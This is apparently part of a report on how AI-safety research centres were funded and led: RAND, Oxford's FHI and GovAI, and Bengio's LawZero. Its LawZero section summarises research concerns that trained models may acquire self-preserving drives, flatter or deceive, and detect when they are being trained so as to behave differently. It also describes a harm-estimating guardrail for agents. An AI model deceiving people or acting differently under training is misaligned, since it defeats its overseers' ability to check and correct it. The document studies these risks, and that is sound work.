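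A project grant gives the funder more control over the work than a discretionary gift does. The Gates Foundation's *RAND Corporation* (2026) describes a grant of $599,732 over 22 months for a national survey of school counselors about advanced math courses. If RAND's researchers wanted to switch to a more important question partway through, they would presumably have to ask the foundation. Matheny could move discretionary money from one technology program to another without writing a proposal.

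A project grant can also be quick when the project is small and clear. Open Philanthropy heard about the Vermont study in June 2014 and approved the grant in July. A discretionary gift saves time later, because the leader already has money to study new questions as they come up.

The weakness of a discretionary gift is that it is hard to hold RAND accountable for the results. Anyone could check whether RAND had delivered the Vermont report on time, but any output could count as success for a fund to "help produce information that policymakers need." It is also harder to tell what a discretionary gift has changed. Suppose RAND would have spent $1 million of its own money on fellowships anyway, and Matheny assigns $3 million of a gift to them. RAND could then move its own $1 million to something else without the funder knowing, so fellowship spending would rise by only $2 million. Open Philanthropy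 considered this problem in the Vermont case and concluded that without its grant, someone cheaper and probably less experienced would write the report.

Open Philanthropy still decides whether to make the next gift. It gave $55 million to start the Georgetown center, but none of its discretionary gifts to RAND exceeded $14 million. Several were for $6 million or less, and they came only months apart. Open Philanthropy could therefore stop at any point and lose little, whether or not it intended this as a safeguard.

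### What Matheny built with it

The training program appears to have become the Technology and Security Policy Fellowship. It was open to undergraduates through mid-career professionals, who worked under RAND researchers, usually for six months, and could renew for up to three years, according to *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*. The graduate school, founded in 1970, is now the RAND School of Public Policy, with campuses in Santa Monica and Washington. It offers master's degrees in technology policy and national security policy, and a doctorate (RAND School of Public Policy's *Public Policy Graduate Programs*).

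RAND has since built a larger group, the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), on the work of the Technology and Security Policy Center and the Meselson Center, which studied biological threats. RAND lists eight research areas for CAST, including the security of frontier AI systems, the computing power needed to train them, AI's demand for energy, and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that might endanger people, animals and plants. CAST is also developing AI analysts to do some of its research. Its staff choose much of their own work, which donors fund. The fellowship continues under the new center's name.

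RAND runs Canary, the most concrete of the programs, with METR, an AI testing nonprofit. The Audacious Project, which gathers money from several donors for large undertakings, raised about $38 million for Canary, including about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). Canary aims to make it possible by 2027 for any new AI system to undergo rigorous safety evaluation before release, according to The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024). RAND's *Canary* adds that RAND's discretionary research funds support related work. The earlier gifts may well have helped attract the Audacious money by paying for AI specialists whom other donors could then back, but the Audacious donors might have chosen RAND anyway.

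The forecasting platform continues Matheny's work on tournaments at IARPA. He thought such tools needed a senior person to protect them, and at RAND he could be that person. The gift funded the platform for two years. Professional forecasters and RAND staff were to use it to inform RAND's research.

By 2026, the gifts had helped produce a research center, a fellowship and new teaching. The benefit to the public is much less certain. RAND lists 694 items under *Philanthropically Supported Research*, but the list covers every donor and subject. A good test, for RAND as for the Georgetown center, would be to track the fellows' next jobs and ask officials which reports had changed a decision.

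### What RAND already had

Matheny spent his first months at Georgetown recruiting a staff and persuading officials to read its work. At RAND he inherited researchers in nearly every area of policy, a graduate school, and clients in the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and dozens of other agencies. A new AI program could draw on economists and nuclear specialists already at RAND. Jim Mitre, a former defense official already directing RAND's international security program, later headed the division containing the technology and biosecurity centers.

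These advantages came with obligations. A RAND president has to oversee military personnel studies, health research and school surveys as well as AI, and answers to a board of trustees. Donors pay RAND's rates, which Open Philanthropy had found high in 2014. People at RAND who have never worked on AI also depend on its reputation for neutrality, which a dispute over one program can damage.

If Matheny leaves, the trustees will choose his successor, who may care much less about AI. The published terms name both Matheny and his office, so they don't settle whether a new president would control any money Matheny had not yet allocated. But the programs now have some protection. Mitre became RAND's chief research officer in January 2026 (RAND (2026)), with authority over all its US research. Jeff Alstott headed the technology center in 2023, and Steph Guerra now directs CAST, according to RAND's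 *Staff*, so the work has already continued under a new manager. Canary has its own donors and an outside partner.

The research fund and the forecasting platform look more vulnerable to Matheny's departure, because they depend on a president who wants them. He has already stayed at RAND about twice as long as he did at Georgetown. RAND's presidents usually stay a long time, but he has usually left his jobs within five years.

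### The dispute over influence

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in President Biden's October 30 executive order on AI, and connected this to the technology billionaires behind RAND's donations. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated the charge in a September 2024 letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Citing Politico, he wrote that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4, which required developers of powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government. He added that the order included all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony to Congress in September 2023.

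Cruz also described a network connecting Open Philanthropy, RAND and the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risk, which matches the gifts of April and October. It also funded Horizon, which places AI specialists in federal agencies and think tanks, including RAND, and Matheny sat on Horizon's board. In the letter, Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, when its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also placed Matheny on the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, but Matheny had left the trust in December 2023.

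RAND has not denied that it contributed to the order. According to Cruz, Matheny had openly acknowledged RAND's help, and a spokesperson later described it as initial recommendations for some provisions. In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, published in September 2025, RAND said that Matheny himself had "no role" in drafting the order and that its researchers had provided technical expertise at policymakers' request. These statements are consistent, but the size of RAND's contribution remains in dispute, since a recommendation can be a sentence of advice or several pages of legal text.

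The same article quotes an unnamed former defense official who accused Matheny of deliberately placing people who shared his fears about AI in government and among its contractors. RAND replied that Matheny believes a wide range of views is essential and wants to encourage talented young people into public service. It said that treating AI as an existential threat was "not the lens" through which it approached the subject. The accusation is weak evidence of Matheny's motives because it is anonymous. But Matheny did urge effective altruists to seek government jobs in his 2017 talk, and he later spent Open Philanthropy's money on training people for technology policy.

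The donations, Matheny's power to allocate them and RAND's help with Biden's executive order are well documented. The claim that the donations caused particular provisions of the order is an inference, and the dates weaken it. Open Philanthropy awarded $10.5 million of the $16 million in the month Biden signed the order, too late to have paid for much of the drafting. The first $5.5 million had arrived six months earlier and could have paid for some of the work. But Matheny had worked in the White House until the year before, and officials there might have asked RAND for help even without the gifts.

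Open Philanthropy didn't address the criticism when it explained the gifts, but it did say the research was meant to help policymakers make "wise decisions". The money was therefore meant to influence policy, and critics are entitled to ask whose idea of a wise decision it served. Moskovitz acted on one part of the complaint in 2025, when he moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, according to the Washington Examiner.

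RAND's general defense is that its findings rest on data and evidence and need not reflect what donors want. Discretionary gifts support this defense somewhat, because the funder does not commission individual reports and has no contract through which to demand a conclusion. But a president who hopes for another gift in a few months knows which subjects the donor cares about and can favor them without being asked. Donors can therefore shift a debate by influencing which questions get studied, even if every report is honest.

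RAND also has more to lose from such a dispute than a new center would. Federal agencies provided about $334 million of its revenue in fiscal 2025, nearly seven times the total of all eight discretionary gifts. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in the first days of his second term, and RAND now stresses that its research on AI evaluations, secure data centers and energy is useful to his administration.

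## Nick Bostrom and Allan Dafoe at Oxford

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at the University of Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects and what might cut them short. He directed it until the university closed it in April 2024. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, started the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) inside FHI. GovAI left Oxford in 2021, when Dafoe took a job at Google's AI company DeepMind. By late 2026, it had about 60 staff and visiting researchers under his successor. The two centers make an unusually close comparison because for several years they shared a host, their largest funder and some of their people.

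### James Martin's gift

James Martin made his money in information technology, wrote more than 100 books and believed that humanity faced a "make or break century". In 2005 he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it paid for FHI, enough to employ a few people for three years.

In *The Misfit Prodigy*, the journalist Tom Ough (2025) reconstructs how Bostrom got the money. Martin had produced a documentary that featured Bostrom, then a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's philosophy faculty. Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher, told Bostrom that Martin planned to pay for research on the future, and Bostrom made his case to the university's fundraising office. FHI staff liked to say that Oxford seated Bostrom and Martin together at dinner and Martin was "blown away". Bostrom told Ough there was no single turning point, and he can no longer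 say which dinner happened when.

Anders Sandberg recalled in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that academic funders like prestige, a track record, a clear target and an established discipline. FHI began with none of these. Bostrom was not yet a senior academic, so unlike Stuart Russell, he had little standing to lend to a new field. Martin was betting on Bostrom's promise at little cost.

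The Oxford Martin School gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, and another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014. This was too little for FHI to work only on its own priorities. At first it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and it took on a European Union project about the ethics of human enhancement. From 2013 the reinsurer Amlin paid £900,000 for research on whether insurers shared a risk by relying on the same catastrophe models. Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first hires, thought the work was useful but not a natural fit for FHI.

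FHI's income rose after Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, his 2014 bestseller about the dangers of advanced AI. Its researchers received $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute in 2015, and the European Research Council gave €2 million. Open Philanthropy then granted £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The two grants totaled more than three times what FHI had received from the Martin School, Amlin and private donors in its first decade.

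Open Philanthropy's money was unrestricted, but FHI still needed the university's approval to hire, and it never spent a large part of the 2018 grant. According to Sandberg, the philosophy faculty had little capacity to process new hires and later stopped them altogether.

### How Bostrom ran the institute

Bostrom told Ough that his researchers were like jewels, and that he wanted to give them a setting with "the smallest possible number of distractions". They didn't have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in journals. Most meetings were about ideas. He hired people for their general thinking ability and their willingness to work on questions that had no settled method.

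As funding grew, staff could set up their own teams. FHI came to work on biological threats, population ethics and AI governance as well as technical AI safety. Around 2010 it also began to wind down its research on human enhancement, which by then seemed less important than catastrophic risks and AI. *Superintelligence* began as one chapter of a book about existential risks (those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects). A grant for the original book would have made it harder to change the subject.

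Oxford made it almost impossible to fire anyone, so Bostrom offered contracts of two or three years, which let him take chances on unproven people. Sandberg estimated that about 30% of Bostrom's hires were offered an extension. FHI had around 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic.

Former FHI researchers have been influential. Jan Leike and Paul Christiano spent time there before they helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback. Owain Evans and two research scholars built a test of whether language models tell the truth, and leading developers still used it in 2025. FHI also ran some of the earliest surveys of when experts expected human-level AI. Ough thinks the world would have taken up these subjects without FHI, but later and with fewer trained people.

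Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that a good part of the research was of low quality and perhaps even harmful to understanding global risk. FHI's greatest success, *Superintelligence*, may also have backfired. Sam Altman, who went on to lead OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on the risks of AI, and Ough wonders whether company leaders like him would have been less alert to the technology's power without it. Bostrom says it is too early to tell whether FHI did good.

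Bostrom protected his own concentration as carefully as his staff's. He worked into the small hours and spent half of each year with his family in Montreal. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations jobs at FHI, knocked on his office door seven or eight times in five years. Bostrom spent little time on relations with the philosophy faculty, according to all the accounts Ough gathered.

### From the freeze to the closure

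Several staff told Ough that those relations worsened after the faculty got a new chair in 2018. In 2020 the faculty barred FHI from hiring and raising money, though it sometimes negotiated exceptions.

The short contracts made the hiring freeze much more damaging. As a rough illustration, if 40 people all had contracts of two or three years, 30% of them got an extension and nobody new could join, the staff would fall to 12 after one round of contracts. The real decline was more gradual because contracts ended at different times and some people had been there for years. But when Singh left in June 2022, FHI was back to its 2017 size.

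FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, and staff said the university took this badly. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had created FHI's two-year program for young researchers, resigned. In a letter to Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt praised his intellectual leadership but wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with staff and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with Oxford. The letter eventually reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom called it well-meaning and said it set FHI back administratively by about a year.

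In January 2023 Bostrom learned that a critic was likely to publish an email he had written in 1996, at 23. In it he claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and spelled out a racial slur. He published the email himself with an apology that some of his staff thought insensitive. The university suspended him while it investigated, and he could not contact his colleagues. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and accepted that his apology was sincere.

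He returned to FHI a few months before it closed. Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who had come about his computer. FHI closed on April 16.

In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute described "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Oxford gave no specific reason in public. In a comment to the philosophy blog Daily Nous, reproduced in the LessWrong discussion *FHI Future of Humanity Institute has shut down 2005 2024*, the university called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers. Bostrom told Ough that Oxford had privately said it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had played no part, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

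### Bostrom's style and Oxford's rules

Any director would have faced some of FHI's troubles. After a funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails, by an administrator's count, before FHI could spend the money. Sandberg wrote that it was nearly impossible to hire senior people whose home discipline was not philosophy. In 2020 Jan Kulveit, who ran a successful COVID-19 forecasting project at FHI, was offered money to expand it worldwide. The university found the grant too hard to accept, partly because it would have paid outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

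FHI caused some of its other troubles itself. Sandberg conceded that it had invested too little in university politics, made serious missteps in dealing with other parts of Oxford, and somewhat failed to reorganize as it grew. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior staff member, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Cremer thought that Bostrom's stubbornness suited a philosopher but not the head of an institute in a political setting.

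People who knew FHI disagree about how to weigh the two. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion thought the end had been inevitable for a while, because no institute can survive under a parent institution hostile enough to ban it from hiring and fundraising. Many staff also believed the faculty meant to throttle them. But almost all the testimony comes from FHI's side. The faculty chair declined to talk to Ough, whose chapter Bostrom hosts on his website, and Sandberg acknowledged that he wrote as an insider.

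A less hostile explanation is that FHI had outgrown the faculty that housed it. Ough writes that it became larger than the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. The 2018 grant was the largest in the faculty's history, and a small office used to replacing a lecturer every few decades may have been overwhelmed. This would fit the reason Oxford gave Bostrom.

The Global Priorities Institute belonged to the same faculty, also studied large questions about the future, and also employed prominent effective altruists. It was still open when Ough wrote, so the faculty's rules alone did not force such a center to close. Ough describes it as more recognizably academic, which suggests that Bostrom could have made his own institute somewhat safer by being more conventional, but would have had to give up the freedom that had attracted his researchers.

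The email can't have started the decline, because the freeze came more than two years earlier. There had also been some warning of the freeze. When FHI staff listed dangers to the institute in a shared document in 2019, many named some form of administrative trouble. Bostrom's neglect of the faculty probably left FHI with few allies there, but it was the faculty that decided to stop FHI's hiring and let its contracts lapse.

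Senior staff looked for a solution and discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics department, leaving the university, or handing management to a chief executive while Bostrom kept control of research. Staff were reluctant to give up the Oxford name. They suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging the move to physics, but have offered no public proof.

### Dafoe's team inside FHI

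Before 2016 Dafoe was a professor at Yale, where he studied peace between great powers and how concern for reputation and honor leads to war, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*. He started a research group on the global politics of AI at Yale in 2016 and moved to FHI in 2017 to set up an AI governance program. In 2018 he turned the program into GovAI and published a research agenda for the field. GovAI grew into FHI's largest team.

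Outside funders made little public case for Dafoe himself. In May 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended $450,000 for GovAI to host two senior researchers and a postdoc. A committee set the amount by pooling its members' judgments, and the short published explanation does not discuss the director. The argument for Jason Matheny at Georgetown was far more detailed. By then Dafoe already had a team at FHI, Bostrom's institute, which had let him build one there. FHI had in effect made the first bet on Dafoe, using unrestricted money from its funders.

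The two centers explain their separation differently. Sandberg wrote that GovAI left to escape the faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. When it announced the move, GovAI said that DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior role, that Oxford would not let him hold both jobs, and that GovAI's status as an Oxford center depended on his appointment. It added that it had already considered becoming a nonprofit, partly to reduce its administrative burden, and that most of its members were based outside Oxford. Both explanations are probably true, in that the restrictions made leaving attractive and the job offer forced a decision.

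### Garfinkel takes over

Dafoe was originally going to stay on as co-leader, but by the time GovAI relaunched as a nonprofit, he was its president and an adviser, and Ben Garfinkel was acting director. Garfinkel had helped found the Yale group, had worked with Dafoe for five years, and led FHI's AI governance team.

Dafoe now worked for an AI company, and a reader of the first announcement asked how GovAI could study the regulation of such companies if he helped run it. The center replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of the relevant decisions. GovAI's *Conflict of Interest* later gave Garfinkel the final say on most matters, while Dafoe chaired a board of advisers whose recommendations were not binding.

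Until 2024, GovAI operated under the legal umbrella of another charity, later called Effective Ventures. It then set up its own American nonprofit with a British subsidiary and replaced the advisers with a formal board, and Dafoe gave up his advisory role, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025).

Open Philanthropy did not treat Dafoe's departure as a reason to stop funding GovAI. It recommended $2,537,600 over two years in December 2021 and $3 million in 2023. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025) records another $2.8 million. With the 2020 grant, these come to almost $8.8 million, about 95% of it committed after GovAI left Oxford. That share exaggerates the change, since FHI's grants had supported Dafoe's team before then.

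### GovAI in 2026

Dafoe's successor has run a much larger organization than Dafoe did, and most of the growth is recent.

| | Full-time staff at end of year | Three-month fellows | Fellowship applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 20 | 24 | 670 |
| 2024 | 30 | 36 | 9,700 |
| 2025 | 40 | 81 | 18,000 |

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the number of 2025 fellows as both 74 and 81, but 81 matches the growth rate it reports. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, nearly twice as much as in 2024. It moved its British office from Oxford to London in April 2025 and planned another office in Washington, DC. GovAI's *Team* lists 60 people in 2026, including 16 scholars, most of them on one-year visits. Garfinkel is executive director, and Dafoe is still an affiliate. The board includes Helen Toner, who now leads the Georgetown center, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former FHI manager who had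 called the institute uncooperative.

The research has become more practical as governments and companies have begun to write rules for AI. One of GovAI's leaders, Markus Anderljung, helped draft the European Union's code of practice for the most capable AI models. Another researcher, Luca Righetti, tried to estimate risk from tests of AI systems' biological knowledge. In his scenario, AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15% to 1%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Outside experts and forecasters who reviewed the work reached similar middle estimates, but with great uncertainty.

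GovAI's fellows carry out their own projects under supervision. About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. GovAI can't credit all of this to the fellowships, because with roughly 220 applicants for each place in 2025, it could choose people who were likely to do well anyway.

### Why GovAI outlasted its founder

FHI closed while Bostrom, its founder, was still in charge, so nobody can know whether it would have survived without him. GovAI had to survive losing its founder and its university at about the same time.

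Legal independence is the best-supported explanation for why the two centers fared so differently. Until 2021 both needed the philosophy faculty's permission to hire. GovAI then left and could hire again, while FHI stayed and shrank, although both worked on subjects that were attracting more interest. The comparison is imperfect because AI governance grew especially fast after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and much of GovAI's growth came after that. But FHI also worked on AI and had millions of pounds it could not spend, and more demand for its research would not have lifted the hiring freeze.

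GovAI could have become independent without a new director, and a bad director could have wasted that independence. Because Garfinkel had been with the group for five years, GovAI was able to keep its research and its funder through the change. FHI also had capable people, including Cotton-Barratt, but none had the authority to run the institute when Oxford suspended Bostrom. A chief executive appointed before 2020 might have repaired FHI's relations with the faculty. By 2023, a successor would have inherited the same freeze and a much smaller staff.

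The fellowships explain less of GovAI's survival than their size in 2025 might suggest. GovAI was already running them when it relaunched, and they gave funders something definite to support, but most of their growth came later. FHI also had programs for young researchers, but these could not help it outlive its founder because the freeze stopped it from admitting people.

Dafoe also left at a good time, though partly by luck. DeepMind's offer and Oxford's refusal of a dual appointment led GovAI to leave while it still had its team and a willing funder. Dafoe then advised Garfinkel for three years. Bostrom's best chance to take his own institute out of Oxford was probably also in 2021, before most of his researchers had gone. He would have had to give up the Oxford name, which his staff valued, and perhaps the unspent part of the 2018 grant, since that money had gone to the university.

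## Yoshua Bengio and LawZero

LawZero is a nonprofit AI laboratory in Montreal that launched on June 3, 2025, and appointed a professional executive about two weeks later. It has never belonged to a university. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is a professor at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for helping develop deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. He wants to build a system that understands the world and makes predictions about it but has no goals of its own.

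When Open Philanthropy backed Stuart Russell in 2016, it had few senior scientists to choose from. By 2025 the field was well known, and donors could choose among many researchers and organizations.

### The founding donors

LawZero (2025) named five donors from its start-up phase: Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences (one of Eric Schmidt's philanthropies) and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A later list pairs Tallinn with the community foundation, so the two may be a single source of money. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025) reported a total of $30 million. Bengio expected this to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). That is about $20 million a year, more than eight times the annual rate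 of Open Philanthropy's 2021 renewal for Russell's center. LawZero plans to train its own models, which takes a great deal of computing.

The launch announcement quotes Bengio at length but none of the donors, and it doesn't state why they gave or how much each contributed. The nearest thing to a donor's explanation dates from eight years earlier. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $2.4 million over four years for safety research in Montreal, including $1.6 million for Bengio and his co-investigators, because it saw his group as "one of the world's preeminent deep learning labs".

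Open Philanthropy had praised Russell for his focus on AI risk, but it had little basis for praising Bengio the same way in 2017. Bengio writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that he spent years playing down his colleagues' warnings and telling himself that any catastrophic risks were remote. He credits ChatGPT with changing his mind in late 2022, though the early grant may have kept safety research going around him.

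The donors of 2025 had much more information to judge by. Bengio had redirected his own research toward safety in 2023, and he had founded Mila, Montreal's large AI institute, so he had a record in building institutions as well as in science. Four months before the launch, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) set out his plan, which he calls Scientist AI. A donor who doubted the plan could still bet on Bengio to find a better one, but the money went to an organization built around Scientist AI.

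### How Scientist AI is supposed to work

Companies usually train a leading AI model to imitate human writing, then to give answers that people approve of. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that both stages can give a system goals that nobody intended. Human writing is full of people trying to survive and get their way, and a system that imitates it may pick up the same drives. A system rewarded for approval may learn to flatter or deceive. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio wrote that his research had long taken human intelligence as its model, and asked whether that was still wise.

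Bengio's alternative centers on a model called the Predictor, which estimates how likely a statement is to be true. It should be able to predict that a swindler will lie without developing goals that would lead it to lie.

Software would first rewrite most of the training text as a record of who claimed what, so that "this drug is safe" becomes "the manufacturer wrote in March that this drug is safe". Only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs would count as facts. The drug's safety is then an unknown that the Predictor has to estimate to explain why the manufacturer wrote the sentence.

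Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Predictor starts with a 50% chance that the drug is safe. It expects the manufacturer to call the drug safe 95% of the time if it is safe and 60% of the time if it isn't. After reading the claim, the Predictor should put the chance of safety at

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.61.

The manufacturer's claim that its drug is safe is weak evidence because the manufacturer would probably have made it even if the drug were unsafe. A clean trial result that is 4.5 times as likely with a safe drug as with an unsafe one would raise the estimated probability that the drug is safe to 88%. A model trained only to imitate would learn that manufacturers write such claims.

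For harder questions, a companion model called the Explainer generates intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor assigns each one a probability, and the system averages over several possible explanations. People can read these statements to see what an answer depends on.

During training, the developers reward the Predictor only for how well it explains a fixed set of data, not for what happens after someone acts on its answers. Bengio and his co-authors call this condition consequence invariance, and they hope it will leave the system with no stake in how events turn out.

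Ordinary code around the Predictor, which people can inspect, decides whether to release an answer. It asks the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer goes out and if it does not, and compares the two as log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If releasing the answer would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.3%, the increase is

ln(0.003/0.997) − ln(0.001/0.999) ≈ 1.10.

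With a threshold of 0.69, which corresponds to a doubling of the odds, the code would withhold the answer.

LawZero wants to use the same check as a guardrail for other developers' AI agents. When an agent proposes an action, the Predictor estimates the chance that it will cause harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if that chance is too high. This assumes doing nothing is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that cases where holding back is dangerous need a separate analysis.

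### Could the Predictor acquire goals anyway?

The main technical objection is that a system trained to predict well might learn to influence the events it predicts. A public forecast of a bank run, for example, can cause the run and so come true. Bengio and his co-authors reply that such a success never feeds back into training, because the data are fixed in advance. Developers are also barred from choosing between versions of the model based on how each version's answers turned out in use. Later events can enter the data for a later model, but only as ordinary records.

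This removes the most obvious way for unwanted goals to arise, but it also constrains the developer. Companies routinely keep the version of a product that works best with real customers, and doing so with the Predictor would bring back the feedback that the design is meant to exclude.

A more difficult version of the objection is that training could produce a dangerous model by accident, without ever rewarding it for being dangerous. The reply here is a theorem:

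probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

When untrained, randomly initialized models are grouped by how well they fit the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous models in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

The authors expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to miss 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If each of those 10,000 misses had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all of them happening would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

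The example shows how much depends on whether errors share a cause, as a neural network's errors often do. If one model in 100 had a blind spot for flattery that made it miss all 10,000 replies, the probability would be 1 in 100. The paper concedes in an appendix that the rarity it relies on can collapse if the training objective barely penalizes the harmful errors. It also says that nobody can compute *R* or *C* directly. The proof is valid, but nearly all the safety comes from assumptions that researchers still have to test.

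A related problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge, is that a model's answers may not reflect what it has learned internally. Bengio and colleagues respond that the Explainer has to express its reasoning in plain statements, and that training penalizes explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent. They accept that this only partly solves the problem, because a network could hold beliefs that never appear in its statements.

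Bengio has been more confident in public. In January, about six months before his team published the safety argument, he told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but adds that the argument rests on assumptions. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the Predictor. LawZero is now working on such agents, which many customers will presumably want.

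### Two presidents

At the launch, Bengio was LawZero's only president and its scientific director. Sixteen days later, Sam Ramadori became co-president and executive director, as Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Ex-BrainBox AI boss to lead Bengio's non-profit lab*. Ramadori had run BrainBox AI, which uses AI to cut buildings' energy use, and had been a managing partner at two investment firms. Bengio leads the science, and Ramadori handles operations and strategy.

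Bengio needed the help because he holds several other positions. He is still a full professor and Mila's scientific adviser. According to his website, he also sits on a United Nations scientific advisory board and chairs the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. He also joined the advisory board of an alignment research project run by Britain and Canada, according to the Government of Canada (2025).

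As co-president, Ramadori can take over budgets, hiring and negotiations with governments. Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford had nobody with that authority when its relations with the university broke down. But Ramadori can't decide whether a proof is sound or which experiment to run next. LawZero has partly addressed this by appointing senior research managers, including Philippe Beaudoin, who co-founded the Montreal company Element AI, and Iulian Serban. Scientist AI is still Bengio's idea, however, and he is the lead author of the main paper on it. Outsiders can't tell how much of his week he spends on the laboratory.

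LawZero added a board in January 2026, chaired by Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation. Its members include the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the former Rolls-Royce chief executive John Rose. LawZero (2026) listed Bengio as a member but not his co-president, Ramadori, so the two are not quite equals. Another member, Valérie Pisano, is chief executive of Mila, where LawZero began. Mila is now LawZero's operating partner, and the partnership gave LawZero experienced colleagues and recruits from the start. It could become awkward if the two organizations compete for the same researchers or money.

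If Bengio left, Ramadori and the board could keep LawZero running, but they would find it harder to replace his reputation, which gave the organization access to donors and ministers. Chairing the safety report adds to that reputation, but it also creates a conflict of interest, because he oversees a review of AI's dangers while raising money for a proposed remedy.

### From philanthropy to government money

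In August 2025, the Gates Foundation gave LawZero an undisclosed amount for safety benchmarks and algorithms. LawZero had by then raised more than US$35 million in total, according to Hemmadi's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (2025). In February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a joint declaration that named the laboratory's work as a possible area for cooperation, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Nvidia donated computing in July.

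On September 16, 2026, the Canadian and German governments announced a much larger sum of up to C$300 million, or a little over US$200 million (LawZero, 2026). The money is to pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada through the data-center companies Hypertec and 5C, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

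For the early donors, this is a qualified success. They paid for about the first year and a half, and governments have offered roughly six times as much to continue. But the governments also have reasons besides safety. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity". A useful Canadian AI system and a domestic data center could meet that aim even if the safety argument failed.

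LawZero chose to be a nonprofit partly to protect itself from market and government pressure. If its announced funding arrives in full, more than four fifths of it will have come from two governments. Nonprofit status won't stop ministers in those governments from asking for quick results before the next budget.

The laboratory has grown from just over 15 researchers at its launch to about 30 employees in 2026. Its publications so far are mostly proposals and theory. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, and proposes increasing a system's intelligence while limiting its goals and means. In an experimental paper on LawZero's *Research* page, the team disturbed the internal activity of existing language models from three families, by blanking part of it or adding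 random noise, and asked the models which sentence had been affected. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. Because developers use similar disturbances in training, a model might be able to recognize that it is being trained and behave differently.

This is a useful warning about current AI, but it isn't evidence that Scientist AI works. Bengio and colleagues specify what the software that rewrites the training data must do, but they don't supply a finished method and leave most testing to future work. They propose testing their claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by training many Predictors from random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those that fit the data about equally well. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it. It matters just as much to potential users whether the guardrail catches more harmful actions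 than an existing model of similar cost.

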